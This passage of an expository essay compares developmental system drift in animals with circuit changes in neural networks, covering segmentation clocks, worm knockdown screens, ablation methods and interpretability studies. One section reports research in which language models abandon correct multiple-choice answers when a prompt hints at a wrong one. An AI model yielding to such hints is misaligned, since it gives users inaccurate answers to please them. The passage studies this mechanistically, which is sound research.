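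Some of this mismatch is measurement noise. When the researchers analysed the same mouse samples twice, they obtained 322 and 764 candidate genes, with only 64 on both lists. Their equipment also covered only about half of the zebrafish's genes. But separate measurements of single genes confirmed some differences. *Dact1* cycles in mice but not in chickens, while *T* and *Gpr177* cycle in chickens but not in mice. *Comparison between Timelines of Transcriptional Regulation in Mammals, Birds, and Teleost Fish* (2016) timed the peaks more precisely and found only *Hes5* in common. *Hes1* was excluded because the signal from its zebrafish counterpart was too noisy. The paper also reported six cycling genes shared by mouse and chicken that had not been reported before, so the exact overlap depends on the analysis.

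Not every part of a pathway has to cycle for the pathway to cycle, so its cycling genes can change while its rhythm persists. If a protein complex needs all its subunits, for example, a cell can produce it rhythmically by making any one subunit rhythmically. *The vertebrate Embryo Clock* (2022) concludes that the pathways have kept oscillating while the oscillating genes within them have varied.

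The mouse and zebrafish clocks are therefore the same at the level of pathways but different at the level of genes. Even a shared pathway can have different roles. In zebrafish, Notch signalling coordinates oscillations that each cell can produce alone. In mice and chickens, cells need it to start and maintain the oscillations. Knowing only that both clocks use Notch is therefore not enough to predict what would happen without it.

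### Sameness at one level without sameness at another

DiFrisco and Jaeger compare four cases level by level. Insects such as crickets form their segments one at a time as the embryo grows, while fruit flies mark out almost all of theirs at once. The flies in the table are a narrower group that includes *Drosophila* and the scuttle fly. In sea urchins, the gene network that builds the adult skeleton has also come to be used in the larva.

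| What is conserved? | Vertebrate somites | Segments across insects | Segments within one group of flies | Sea urchin larval skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developmental process | Yes | Depends on the group compared | Yes | Yes |
| Gene network | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Individual genes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Regulatory DNA | Unknown | No | No | Unknown |

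No row has the same answer throughout, so biologists can't infer sameness at one level from sameness at another.

DiFrisco and Jaeger use the term "causality horizon" for the lowest level at which the causes of a shared trait are conserved. For vertebrate somites, they place it at the dynamics of the process that forms them, above the detailed interactions between genes. Findings below this level in one species do not reliably apply to another.

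### Criteria from the philosophy of biology

To decide whether two developmental processes are homologous, DiFrisco and Jaeger propose six kinds of evidence:

- the same parts
- the same outcome
- the same place and time relative to other processes
- the same dynamics
- dynamics too complex to have plausibly evolved twice
- plausible intermediate forms

To describe the dynamics of a process, researchers write equations for how the amounts of gene products change and work out which stable states the system can reach from each starting point. They then vary the parameters, such as the rate at which cells make a protein, and find where stable states appear or disappear. Two processes have the same dynamics if the resulting maps of stable states have the same layout. A process can therefore keep its dynamics while it gains and loses genes.

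This criterion can give a negative answer, but it isn't decisive, because none of the six criteria is necessary or sufficient. DiFrisco and Jaeger don't expect a fixed procedure for weighing them to be found. They regard the two ways of making insect segments as versions of one ancestral process when all insects are compared, but as different processes when the question is what is new in insects with complete metamorphosis, such as flies, bees and beetles. Models support the idea of one ancestral process, since the fly's gap genes produce oscillations that die away, and small changes in parameters would make them continue as they do in crickets. Still, a sufficiently flexible model could connect almost any two processes, so the criterion's reliability depends on how well experiments support the model.

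The philosopher Alan Love sets a stricter standard in his 2024 book *Evolution and Development*. For him, a conserved mechanism has particular kinds of parts, organised in a specific way, that produce a typical result at a definite place and time in the body. One example is the signalling loop that maintains the boundaries between segments in arthropods such as insects, spiders and crustaceans. Cells on one side of a boundary make a signal called Hedgehog, which causes their neighbours to make a Wnt signal, and the Wnt signal keeps the first cells making Hedgehog. The number of Wnt proteins varies between species, but the loop remains. In the frontmost segments of the head, however, both the parts and their organisation have changed so much that Love no longer counts it as the same mechanism.

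This criterion is usable because it can exclude cases. But Love also lets biologists choose how abstractly to describe the context and the result. This makes the criterion much easier to satisfy, because almost any difference in outcome would disappear with enough abstraction. For example, he accepts that a signalling pathway can count as conserved even though it controls larval formation in soil worms, metamorphosis in insects and puberty in mammals, because all three are related to reproduction.

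Love and his colleagues have also proposed a narrower concept, the character identity mechanism. A character is a body part, and its identity is what makes it a wing, for example, rather than a leg. They suggest that a conserved mechanism in the middle of development fixes this identity. The signals that activate the mechanism can evolve, and so can the genes it switches on, which determine what the particular wing looks like. Such a mechanism has many different parts, and feedback keeps it active. Removing a part prevents the character from developing, and nothing else in the embryo can replace the mechanism.

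Researchers can test for these features in a single species before comparing it with another. *C. elegans*, for instance, can make a secondary vulval cell in more than one way, so the signalling that assigns this fate seems to lack the last feature. The concept therefore does not predict that this signalling will stay the same. According to DiFrisco and Jaeger, the vertebrate segmentation clock does not qualify either. However, biologists could reclassify any mechanism found to have drifted as a mere input or output. To avoid this, they would have to identify the mechanism in one species first and commit to a prediction for the other.

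Character identity mechanisms may also be rare. *Spatially and Temporally Distributed Complexity* (2022) warns that there is no prior reason to expect each major body part to have its own regulatory module, though it does not rule out such mechanisms.

### Five ways of matching components

Interpretability researchers need similar criteria when they report that two models have "the same" circuit. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes of correspondence along which a finding about one model might hold for another. He borrows the approach from neuroscience, where researchers match cells by gene activity, function, timing and connections. The last column of the table is an assessment of how useful each axis would be for models that share inherited weights.

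| Axis | What has to match | Use within a model lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Essential, but requires experiments on both models |
| Developmental | When the component appears during training | Little use if it appeared before the models separated |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth in the network | Useful, because descendants inherit positions |
| Relational | Which other components it works with | Useful for detecting rewiring |
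| Configurational | Where it lies in the space of weights or activity | Useful at first, less so as models diverge |

Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or word fragment) and predict the token that followed it. Across models of many sizes, they appear at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and they work with heads that attend to the previous token.

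Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on these previous-token heads. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and examined each model at 16 checkpoints. He gave the models sentences from ten English stories and calculated, for every head,

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the share of the head's attention that goes from token i to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A score of 1 would mean that the head attends only to the previous token.

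In models of all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the highest score in each model at each checkpoint accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and peaked higher. The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model they tended to form in the third or fourth layer, depending on the seed, and across sizes they showed only some tendency towards the middle layers.

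The regular timing is partly to be expected, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be strongly correlated. Trott also defined the heads by where they direct attention and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. The study therefore provides little evidence about the functional axis, which he considers the only one strictly necessary for claiming that two circuits do the same thing.

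The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so we have no reason to expect the first head in a layer to match the first head in the same layer of a model trained from another seed. But each head in a fine-tuned model starts with the weights of the head in the same position in the base model. If a function has moved to another head during fine-tuning, that is evidence of drift, similar to gene 5 taking over from gene 0 in the simulated plants.

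### The clock and the pizza

Two people can agree on every detail of how two networks work and still disagree about whether the networks use the same mechanism. This can happen with small networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described two ways networks solve this task, which they called the clock and the pizza.

Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. If the clock face has *p* hours, the number *a* lies at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is the whole number of times the sequence of numbers goes round the circle. With 12 hours and *k* = 1, consecutive hours are 30 degrees apart.

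The clock algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer *c* as cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when *c* is correct.

The pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between *a* and *b*. Its coordinates are

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

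The part in brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. To identify the line, the network can measure how far the midpoint lies along the line for each answer *c* and how far it lies to the side of that line. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × (|cos θ| − |sin θ|), where θ = w(a + b − c)/2

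This is also highest when *c* is correct, because θ is then a multiple of 180 degrees. But the score now has a factor that depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. On a 12-hour clock face, four pairs that all add up to 2 give different results:

| Pair | Clock: score of the correct answer | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Pizza: score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 30° | 1 |
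| 8 + 6 | 1 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | None | 0 |

The directions 30° and 210° are opposite ends of the same line. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of *k*, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

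Researchers have since argued that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm at a more abstract level. Both place numbers on circles and add up scores that peak at the correct sum. Since cos 2θ = (|cos θ| − |sin θ|)(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), the pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)| and divided by a number between 1 and 1.41.

Whether this common description is good enough depends on what we want to predict. It is enough to predict that deleting one of the circles from either network removes that circle's contribution to the scores. But to predict the effect of adding random noise to the scores from a single circle, we need to know how the network combines the two points. The pizza should make most of its mistakes on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle, whereas the clock's mistakes should not depend on the difference between the numbers. Real networks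 may be harder to classify than the formulas suggest, because one network can run both algorithms in parallel.

### Testing for a shared algorithm without describing it

Researchers found the clock and pizza algorithms through detailed analysis, which they can't repeat for every pair of models. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without having to describe the algorithm. They define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of abstraction, and an implementation as a model that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

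The test starts by making variants of each model. Researchers change components on which the behaviour does not depend, so the variants should still use the original algorithm. They then draw two variants of model A and one of model B and record the internal activity of all three on the same inputs. For each pair, they measure how accurately a linear transformation can convert one variant's activity into the other's and back. If the first variant of A is at least as close to the second variant of A as it is to the variant of B, they count one point. They do the same with the roles of A and B exchanged, and repeat the whole procedure *n* times. If *s* is the total number of points, the result is

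congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If A and B use the same algorithm, a variant of A should be closer to its sibling only about half the time. In ten rounds, the two directions might give 6 and 5 points, so s/n is 1.1 and the congruity is 0.9. If every variant is closer to its own sibling, each direction gives 10 points, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. But if one direction gives 10 points and the other none, the congruity is 1, even though the models are easy to tell apart. This could happen if one model's variants differ from each other much more than the other's do, so checking the two directions separately is useful.

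Sun and Toneva first tried the method on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

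They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, which found the same circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, for reasons that remain unclear.

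The families also differ in their training data and design, which could lower the score even if their algorithms were the same. The test doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but researchers must know roughly which components belong to the circuit before they can make variants safely.

Sun and Toneva prove an upper limit on how different two interpretations can be, given how similar the models' activity is. The limit depends partly on the level of description, through a quantity they call interpretive compression, which measures how much two implementations of the same interpretation can differ. A vague interpretation has many dissimilar implementations, so its compression is high and the limit is loose. Even identical activity then guarantees little about whether the interpretations are equivalent.

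### A rule for choosing the level

A practical rule is to choose the coarsest description that still predicts the effects of the interventions the user cares about. The user first lists those interventions, such as disabling a component, adding noise or training the model further. They then describe the mechanism as simply as possible and predict what each intervention will do in both systems. If a prediction fails, they add detail until it succeeds. The mechanisms are the same at that level if one description correctly predicts the effects in both systems.

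| Systems | Intervention | What the description must include | Same mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* and *C. briggsae* | Reducing *lin-3* | The signal that induces the vulva | Yes |
| *C. elegans* and *C. briggsae* | Killing the anchor cell partway through induction | How strongly cells respond to the signal, and when | No |
| Mouse and zebrafish | Blocking Notch signalling in the segmentation clock | What Notch contributes to the oscillations | No |
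| Clock and pizza | Deleting one circle | The circles and the scores | Yes |
| Clock and pizza | Adding noise to the scores | How the network combines the two points | No |

The rule favours coarse descriptions because a detailed enough one will always reveal a difference. Any two checkpoints of a model have different weights, for example, and most of those differences don't matter to someone who wants to know whether an earlier finding still holds.

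One objection is that the rule makes sameness depend on the user, so two researchers can compare the same pair of models and correctly reach opposite conclusions. Biologists already face a similar problem. DiFrisco argues that there are several non-equivalent ways to divide an organism into characters. Under this rule, researchers can state how fast mechanisms drift at a given level but not in general, so they have to report the level and the list of interventions along with the result.

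The rule may also seem circular, because we choose the level using the results of interventions, and those results are what we wanted to predict. We can partly solve this by choosing the level with some of the interventions and testing it on the others. Researchers can also do most of this work on the older model, which they have usually studied more closely, and make only a few checks on the new one.

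A more technical problem is how to match the description to the parts of each system. Sun and Toneva point out that if any matching is allowed, however complicated, a trivial description fits every circuit, and they cite work showing that the problem persists under mild assumptions for other descriptions. A complicated enough matching could itself do the calculation that the network was supposed to be doing. The user therefore has to restrict the matching in advance, for example to linear transformations. This restriction can make a correct description appear not to fit, because a network may represent the same information in a form that no linear transformation can recover.

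Levels don't always form a series from coarse to fine, either. DiFrisco and Jaeger describe how different but overlapping sets of gap genes produce switches at the front of the fly embryo and fading oscillations at the rear. Describing this network by its genes divides it differently from describing it by its activities, and neither description is a finer version of the other. There may then be two adequate descriptions, neither coarser than the other, and the user has to report the results for both.

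The most serious limitation is that the list of interventions can be incomplete. Nobody comparing *C. elegans* with *O. tipulae* would have thought to list damage to the plexin gene, for example, which turned out to affect the two species differently. A description that holds for every intervention on the list may fail for the next one someone tries, such as a new kind of input to a language model or another round of fine-tuning. Users who can't foresee how a model will be changed should therefore choose a finer level than their current list requires.

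## Step three: disable the same part in both systems

Once researchers have chosen a level of description, they can disable the corresponding part in each system and compare the effects. For example, three *Caenorhabditis* species form the same vulval pattern when undisturbed, but respond differently when a researcher kills the anchor cell. McColgan and DiFrisco consider such experiments close to a gold standard for identifying system drift because they connect a particular part to a change in the trait, which measurements of undisturbed systems don't do on their own.

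### What observation leaves open

The reef-building corals *Acropora digitifera* and *A. tenuis* separated about 50 million years ago, but their embryos still look alike during gastrulation, when cells rearrange into distinct layers. *Developmental system drift and modular gene regulatory networks shape gastrulation in Acropora* (Ossa-Gómez, Rodríguez-Cabal and Reyes-Bermúdez, 2025) reports RNA measurements from both species before, during and after this stage. Of the 1,629 matched pairs of genes whose activity changed in both corals, only 215, or 13 per cent, followed a similar pattern over the three stages.

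Differences in timing may explain part of this mismatch. Many genes that were most active after gastrulation in one species were most active during it in the other. There was also more data for *A. digitifera*, which made its less active genes easier to detect.

Even perfect measurements would not show which of these genes gastrulation depends on. A gene can be active in an embryo without helping to form the layers. Another may be essential but only need to exceed some minimum level, so its exact pattern would hardly matter. Ossa-Gómez and colleagues suggest that 370 gene pairs that were more active at the gastrula stage in both corals may belong to an ancestral core network. Testing this would require disabling some of them in each species.

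Comparisons of activity in neural networks have the same weakness, because a layer's activity can change a great deal without affecting the behaviour under study. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examines four language models on six datasets. It separates the question of how much fine-tuning changed the activity in each layer from the question of which components the fine-tuned model needs.

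### A knockdown screen in two worms

*C. elegans* and *C. briggsae* suit this kind of comparison because their cells divide in nearly the same order and at the same times until the embryo has about 350 cells. In *Comparative RNAi Screens in C. elegans and C. briggsae*, Verster, Ramani and colleagues (2014) chose genes whose loss has a visible effect in *C. elegans* and that have a single counterpart in *C. briggsae*. They used RNA interference to reduce the activity of 1,333 genes, one at a time, in both species, then looked for effects such as sterility, slow growth and dead embryos.

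At first, 679 genes seemed to have different effects in the two species, but many of these differences could have come from the method. The worms absorbed the interfering RNA from bacteria they ate. *C. briggsae* can't normally do this, so the researchers used a strain with an added *C. elegans* gene that allows it. Knockdown was more complete in this strain than in *C. elegans*.

For 508 genes, the effect was stronger in *C. briggsae*. The researchers excluded all of them because more complete knockdown could explain the difference. As a partial check, they tested 111 of these genes in a *C. elegans* strain that is unusually sensitive to RNA interference, and for 40 of them the effect was stronger than in ordinary *C. elegans*.

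A weaker effect in *C. briggsae* is better evidence, because more complete knockdown should have made it stronger. But it could also mean that a particular piece of RNA had failed to work. The researchers therefore retested the 204 genes with weaker effects, where possible with RNA aimed at a different part of the gene, and 91 passed. (The two groups add up to more than 679, perhaps because some genes had a stronger effect on one trait and a weaker effect on another.)

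These 91 genes are about 7 per cent of those tested. Verster and colleagues estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of the 91 reflect real differences. They measured the RNA remaining after knockdown for eight genes, and in one case the knockdown had simply worked less well in *C. briggsae*.

The true share of genes with different effects is probably higher than 7 per cent. The sensitive strain reproduced the stronger effect for only 36 per cent of the excluded genes that the researchers checked, so some of the others may differ for biological reasons. An automated system that counted and measured offspring also found 57 more differences among 324 other genes. It confirmed only 26 of 50 genes from the list of 91, although most of the rest had effects it could not easily detect, such as changes in movement. The screen also left out genes that matter only in *C. briggsae*.

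Transcription factors were over-represented among the 91 genes whose effects differed, and genes involved in making proteins were under-represented. Fewer than 5 per cent of the oldest genes had different effects, compared with more than 15 per cent of those known only from *Caenorhabditis*.

Disabling a gene can have different effects in two species even if the gene itself hasn't changed. Reducing *bli-5* activity causes blisters in the outer layer of *C. elegans* but not of *C. briggsae*. When the researchers put the *C. briggsae* gene into *C. elegans* worms with a faulty copy, it worked as well as the *C. elegans* gene, so the relevant change must lie in other genes. For *sac-1*, the change was in the gene's regulatory DNA. The *C. briggsae* version could not replace the *C. elegans* version in *C. elegans*, but its protein-coding part could when controlled by *C. elegans* regulatory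 DNA.

None of six attempts clearly traced a difference to the protein itself, though several were inconclusive. *The Same but Different* (Haag, 2014), a commentary on the screen, suggests that system drift comes mainly from changes in gene regulation, which also alter the conditions in which other genes act. Similarly, if disabling an attention head in a neural network has a new effect after fine-tuning, the head's own weights may be unchanged, and the components that supply its input or use its output may have changed instead.

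### Essential genes in humans and mice

Researchers can't deliberately disable genes in people, but they can learn from natural mutations. The University of Michigan's *Study: Mouse can do without man's most treasured genes* describes a comparison by the evolutionary biologists Ben-Yang Liao and Jianzhi Zhang. They took 120 genes that humans need to survive to reproductive age and be fertile, and looked up what happened when other researchers deleted the same genes in mice. Of these genes, 22 per cent were not essential in mice. According to McColgan and DiFrisco, spare copies of the genes did not explain the differences, but system drift may explain some of them.

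However, an unexpectedly large share of these genes code for proteins in the vacuole, a cell compartment that breaks down waste. Without these proteins, waste builds up in both species, but mice often reproduce before the damage becomes serious. So the proteins may do the same job in both species, and the results may differ because a mouse needs them for less time before it reproduces. Classifying genes as essential or non-essential can make a difference in lifespan look like a difference in mechanism.

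*Insights from human NF-κB knockouts* compares longer lists of genes that each species can do without. Of 4,913 such genes in mice, only 1,870, or 38 per cent, were also on the human list. The mouse list comes from deliberate deletions in the laboratory, but the human list comes from variation in the general population. The other 62 per cent are therefore not necessarily essential in humans, since some may be missing only because nobody has yet found a person without them. Individual genes give clearer evidence. Mice need *Otop1* to form the mineral particles in the inner ear that help with balance, but people can lack a working copy with no apparent effect.

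### Ways to disable part of a network

Disabling part of a neural network is much easier, because a researcher with access to the weights can replace any component's output with another value. The choice of value affects the result. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) discusses three options. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and activation patching replaces it with the component's output on a different input.

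Suppose an attention head outputs 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular. Further training lowers these values to 3 and 1, and later layers adjust so that the model behaves as before. The head still distinguishes plural from singular by a difference of 2. If we disable it on a plural sentence, the three methods change its output as follows:

| Method | Older version | Newer version |
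|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11 to 0 | 3 to 0 |
| Mean ablation | 11 to 10 | 3 to 2 |
| Patching from a singular sentence | 11 to 9 | 3 to 1 |

Zero ablation makes a much larger change in the older version, so a researcher using it could conclude that the model now depends less on this head. Hanna and colleagues warn that components rarely output zero in normal use, so setting them to zero can give later layers values unlike any they received in training, and performance may fall for that reason alone. Mean ablation causes this problem less often, and patching avoids it by using a value that the component actually produces. None of the three methods can correct for a change in what a unit computes, as in the earlier two-unit network, where removing the first unit had different effects before and after the change.

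These methods show whether a behaviour depends on a component, but not whether the component is enough to produce it. To test that, researchers keep a proposed circuit intact, disable everything else and check whether the behaviour remains.

### Three separately trained models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, disabled attention heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which inherit no trained weights from one another. Each model uses about one billion parameters per token, though OLMoE has seven billion in total.

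One task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. All three models scored the correct name higher than the other on more than 99 per cent of 500 prompts. Xu then selected groups of heads by where they attend. These were previous-token heads, induction heads, and two groups defined by what they attend to at the end of the sentence. Name-moving heads attend mainly to the correct name, while subject-suppressing heads attend to the name that occurs twice and make the model less likely to choose it.

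Xu replaced each group's outputs with their averages and recorded how often the correct name was still the model's top prediction. The table shows the change in percentage points, with the original accuracy in the column headings.

| Heads disabled | Pythia (90.4%) | OLMo (87.8%) | OLMoE (58.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Subject-suppressing | −33 | −32 | +1 |
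| Name-moving | +7 | −17 | −18 |

The group of heads that lowers accuracy the most when disabled is different in each model. To check that these effects were specific to the chosen heads, Xu also disabled ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Disabling OLMo's subject-suppressing heads lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with an average of 7 for the random sets. Disabling OLMoE's name-moving heads lowered it by 18 points, compared with an average of less than 1 for the random sets.

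Pythia and OLMo are more alike than their leading groups suggest. Disabling the subject-suppressing heads lowers their accuracy by almost the same amount, and the main difference is that Pythia also depends on its previous-token heads. OLMoE is harder to compare because it started at 58.6 per cent, so it could not have lost 82 points. Its starting accuracy was lower mostly because it predicted words other than the two names. Disabling its subject-suppressing heads barely changed accuracy, but the correct name's lead over the other name in raw score shrank from 3.95 to 0.95.

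The other three tasks were to complete a range of years with a later year, to continue a sequence such as the days of the week, and to recall which city each of two people lives in. Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model have the same leading group with an effect of similar size. The results for the city task fit this claim poorly. Previous-token heads were the leading group in both OLMo and OLMoE, and disabling them lowered performance by 32 and 38 points, respectively. These two models also have the most similar training data.

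Pythia differs from the other two models in both data and design, so the experiment can't show which of these causes the differences in results. The experiment also covers only one training run of each model, and another seed might have produced a different leading group. Because Xu chose heads by their attention patterns, the experiment would have missed an important head with an unexpected pattern. The prompts may also have affected the results. On the same task, GPT-2 Small favoured the correct name only 57 per cent of the time, a surprisingly low rate for the model in which researchers first mapped this circuit.

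These results concern convergence, not system drift. They show roughly how much mechanisms can differ between models that did not inherit them, which is a useful comparison for models that did.

### Parts that change while the algorithm stays

Studies of related models have mostly found more continuity. In 2024, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each of a model's 154 public checkpoints, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when every other connection carried activity from an altered sentence. They used gradients to estimate which connections mattered, because testing each one would have taken too long.

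After a model had learned a task, the membership of its circuit tended to settle, especially in larger models, but it could still shift considerably late in training. Some heads gradually stopped performing their function while the model's accuracy stayed the same. For the task with Mary and John, different heads took over parts of the work, but the overall algorithm did not change, so this is qualitative drift only at the level of individual heads.

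*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined entity tracking, the ability to keep track of the things a text mentions. Models fine-tuned on mathematics are much better at this than their base model. Mostly the same circuit performed the task before and after fine-tuning, and in each model it tracked the position of the correct entity. The fine-tuned models improved mainly because they handled this positional information better. When the researchers ran the base model's circuit inside the fine-tuned models, it did better than the whole base model.

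Language models often abandon a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, searched for the attention heads responsible. At the point where the model answers, they replaced a head's output with that head's output on the same question without the hint. In three models, doing this for eight heads reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the changed answers, across four kinds of hint. Doing it for eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent.

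When Gupta and colleagues used plain text, the base models often gave in to hints, and further training significantly reduced this fault in four of six models. In a chat format, most base models rarely give in, because they rarely answer correctly in that format in the first place. Testing only in a chat format can therefore make the fault seem to come from training a model as an assistant, so researchers need to specify the prompt format as part of the conserved function.

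Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, hints changed its answers at least as often as they changed those of a version trained on 939,000 examples. The team had already identified eight important heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a separate descendant of the same base. Patching the same eight heads in the fine-tuned models reversed 54 to 73 per cent of the changed answers, compared with at most 3 per cent for random heads. The two descendants therefore depend on many of the same heads, as we would expect if both inherited them.

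In the same work, a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. For suggested answers, most of this increase came from changes to attention in six middle layers. Training seems to have kept the heads but changed when and how strongly they influence the answer. This resembles quantitative drift but isn't a strict example, because the behaviour changed too. The evidence is limited to multiple-choice questions, since the same heads play only a modest role in free-form answers.

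*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) ranked the connections in base models and their instruction-tuned versions by estimated importance for anchoring, the tendency of a number in the prompt to pull an estimate towards it. It then compared the top 5 per cent from each model. Base and tuned versions shared 64 to 66 per cent of these connections, whereas two random selections of that size would share about 5 per cent. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared only 66 to 71 per cent, so instruction tuning made little more difference than changing the anchor. A shared connection may have different roles in the two models, however, so the overlap is stronger evidence that they use the same parts than that they use the same algorithm.

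### When the algorithm changes

Clear cases of a changed algorithm are harder to find. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a shift when further training converts an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model. An autoregressive model predicts each word from the words before it, while a masked diffusion model fills in hidden words and can use the text on both sides of them. This conversion changes what information the model can use, so it is a much larger intervention than most fine-tuning. The result suggests that a model trained from another model's weights won't necessarily keep its algorithm, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary updates replace an algorithm.

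*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes attention heads that emerge during training for reasoning. These heads may only support new abilities, so their presence alone does not show that the algorithm behind an older behaviour has changed. To test this, researchers could choose a task that the base model already performed and disable the new heads in the later version. If performance falls much further than when they disable random heads, the older behaviour now depends on heads that it did not previously need.

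It is also easier to show that a model's parts have changed than that its algorithm has. Ablating each head shows directly whether the model has begun to rely on different heads. To show that the algorithm has changed, researchers need to derive a testable prediction from a description of the old algorithm and find that the prediction fails in the new model. Most studies of fine-tuning report only evidence that parts have changed, so known cases of changed algorithms may be scarce partly because researchers have rarely looked for them.

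### Errors that hide or imitate a difference

An ablation can give the wrong impression in both fields, usually for one of five reasons.

| Error | Possible false conclusion | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Backup components | The part has no role | Disabling several parts together does more damage than the separate effects add up to |
| Incomplete knockdown | The system no longer needs the part | A second method has a stronger effect, or the part remains active |
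| Unsuitable ablation method | The part has become more or less important | The result depends on the replacement value |
| Wrongly matched parts | The mechanism has changed | The supposed counterparts behave differently before anyone disables them |
| Missing controls | The chosen parts are special | Random parts have a similar effect |

Backup components are a particular problem in large models. In Pythia, disabling the name-moving heads raised accuracy by 7 points, and disabling the subject-suppressing heads lowered it by 33. If these effects added up, disabling both groups would have lowered accuracy by 26 points, but it fell by 53, and on average the model gave the wrong name a higher score than the correct one. Xu takes this as evidence of a redundant pathway. Worms can have similar redundancy. *P. pacificus* usually forms a vulva when it lacks only *mom-2* or only *lin-18*, but almost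 never when it lacks both.

This may help explain an apparent conflict. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* identifies name-moving heads as major contributors in Pythia, but Xu found that Pythia 1B does slightly better without them. The heads may contribute in a normal run but be replaceable when a researcher disables them. The two studies also used different methods to select and test heads, which could equally explain the disagreement.

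A backup may be active all along, or it may contribute more only after the main component is disabled, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Measuring the backup's output before and after the ablation would distinguish these cases. Either kind of backup can mislead someone comparing two versions of a model. If further training added a backup but left the original circuit intact, disabling that circuit would do little harm, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using it. The simulated plants went through such a stage, when gene 5 had begun to activate gene 8 but the old link still existed.

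Accuracy can also fail to show a partial loss. When Xu disabled the OLMo heads selected for the task with years, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but the raw-score lead of correct over incorrect answers fell by about 2 from 5.0. Reporting both measures reveals such losses.

Replacing a head's output removes its contribution completely, but knockdown in a network can still be incomplete if a researcher disables only some of the heads that perform a function, or disables them at only one position in the text. Gupta and colleagues found that the response to hints was spread over more heads in one larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, than in the smaller ones. If researchers disable the same number of heads in two models, the one with the more widely spread mechanism can seem to rely little on those heads. Disabling more heads step by step and plotting the effect would show this.

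When Verster and colleagues checked their matched genes, they found no other plausible match for 72 per cent of the pairs. Evolutionary trees or neighbouring genes on the chromosome supported most of the other pairs. Matching attention heads across separately trained models is less reliable. Xu looked for "successor heads", which help to continue a sequence and normally attend to the most recent item. The best match in Pythia gave 7 per cent of its attention to the most recent item and 91 per cent to the one before it. It met the selection rule but was probably a different kind of head.

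A poor match can reverse the result. For the task about where people live, disabling the five heads selected in Pythia raised accuracy from 49 to 86 per cent. Four of them mainly attended to the first token, and they seem to have interfered with the task. Xu replaced them with heads that did not mainly attend to the first token, and disabling the new set lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same correction failed in OLMo, where heads that attend to the first token contributed to the task. Disabling the heads one at a time revealed which helped and which interfered.

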